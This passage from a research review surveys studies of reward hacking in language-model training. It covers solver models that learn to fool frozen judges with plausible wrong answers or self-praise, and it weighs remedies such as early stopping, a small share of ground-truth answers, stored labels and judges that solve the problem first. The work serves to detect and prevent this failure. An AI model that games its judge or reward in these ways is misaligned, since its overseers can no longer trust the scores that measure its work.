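Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured such failures by deliberately planting a weakness in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer, and tracked the ordinary score separately. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It started between step 68 and step 478, so a run that looks healthy after 400 steps may still develop the problem later. Exploitation usually started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

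General benchmarks didn't reliably reveal the problem either. After training on instruction-following tasks, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 compared with 8.5.

### What sets the pace

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares two views of judge hacking, using 12 pairs of solvers and frozen judges on school maths. One view is that hacking depends on the distance between solver and judge, so a judge is safe as long as it stays well ahead. The other is that the judge's own quality matters more. The judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. The table shows the six pairs with judges from the Qwen2.5 family. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one,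 so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Solver | Judge | Judge's AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start → late training | Solver's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
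| 1.5B | 7B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

The fourth row is the closest to self-judging. At the start, the judge accepted 80% of right answers and its J was about 0.25. During training, the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, J fell to 0.02 or less, and accuracy dropped by 18 points. If the judge's errors had been random, accuracy should have improved in theory. Training the same solver with true answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so the judge caused the drop. For the 0.5B solver, even true answers brought no clear gain.

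Across all 12 pairs, better judges were fooled less in the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the extent of the hacking. The evidence on speed comes mainly from two comparisons that Wang chose in advance. In one, the 3B judge's rate of false acceptances rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge, even though the 3B judge was further ahead of its 0.5B solver than the 7B judge was of its 1.5B solver. If the size of the lead determined the speed of the hacking, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach that point.

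This counts against distance as the main influence, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved the problems about as well as the solver did. So the case where a solver is clearly more capable than its judge, which is likely late in a successful loop, remains almost untested. Size doesn't reliably predict a judge's quality. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge was fooled least and the OLMo judge most.

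The wrong answers in these runs mostly looked ordinary. One solution correctly found that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Someone reading quickly could easily miss that error, unlike the repeated "1" in the majority-answer runs. Accuracy during training could also be misleading. With the 3B judge, the 1.5B solver's randomly sampled answers became 23 points more accurate by step 50, but its answers hardly improved when it always chose the likeliest next token, so it had mostly become more consistent.

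### Stopping early

Good evidence supports early stopping, but the method needs some labelled examples. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with answers, and used them to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small set was enough to keep most of the gain. The labelled examples should come from the task the model is training on, since a general benchmark can fail to show the damage.

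Stopping training also limits what the method can achieve. The judge can still be exploited, and on DAPO the best version did much worse than training with true answers. CoNL's curves are stable but cover only 100 steps, and some of the failures above took hundreds of steps to appear, although steps aren't directly comparable between methods.

Self-judged training can run longer on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the model's attempts agreed most, a subset that can be selected without an answer key. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes through these problems, and it reached about the same level as training with true answers on the full set. The reward quickly approached 0.9, which may have left little signal to change the model, for better or worse. They note that longer training could still end in collapse.

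### Adding a little ground truth

To allow training to continue, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the training problems. With answers for 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable in the long run, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. Averaging four different judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Similarly, Zhou found that training on the verdict of a panel that had to be unanimous raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%.

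Rentschler and Roberts suggest that 1% is enough because the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. Another possible explanation is the reward formula. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 99% for one persuasive wrong answer and 95% for another. Their log rewards differ by only 0.04. If the judge can see the true answer, it might give 99% to a right solution and 1% to a wrong one, a difference of 4.6. The method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a problem with a known answer can push the model about 100 times as hard as one without. Ordinary GRPO does divide by it, which would remove most of this difference, and 1% might then be too little.

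This is probably the most promising remedy when self-judged training has to run long, but the evidence comes from one base model on school maths.

### Separating grades from the reward

In the wireheading experiment, inflation fell substantially when an outside score set the reward. This is strong evidence about what caused the inflation, but an outside score isn't much of a remedy, because self-judging is supposed to replace such scores.

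Fixing the labels before training starts is a weaker kind of separation. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote once on every problem, then trained on the stored majority answers. Performance was about as good as with fresh votes, and training was much more stable. A model that answers "1" to everything gets no reward when the stored answer is 12. But training still reinforces errors in the stored answers, and essays have no single answer to store.

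Freezing a judge gives less protection than freezing labels, because a frozen judge still reads whatever the solver writes. All of Wang's judges were frozen. Zhou made the verdict depend less on the solver's text by requiring the judge to write down its own answer first. Under this requirement, Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer before judging.

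Requiring the judge to commit to a solution first worked so well largely because the judge could solve 93% of the problems when it reasoned, while the solver, prevented from reasoning, managed about 20%. A 1.7B model that judged programs, and whose own solutions were mostly wrong, became slightly easier to fool under the same requirement. The requirement adds little overhead and is worth using when the judge is a good solver, but it can't help much on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

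### Retraining the judge

Updating the judge helps only if the update adds new information about quality. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen judge and one that changed with the solver, and the changing judge later failed in their long run. Its weights changed, but nothing in the loop trained it to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, the recalibrated judge's judgments stayed close to reality because its updates used the results of real experiments.

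Training a judge well once is also not enough. Liu and colleagues' judges learned from more than 100,000 of the reference judge's scores and agreed with it closely on ordinary responses, yet solvers still learned to exploit them. Retraining a judge would require examples of what the solver currently writes, labeled by a source the solver hasn't already learned to mislead. The solver has probably already learned to mislead copies of the same model.
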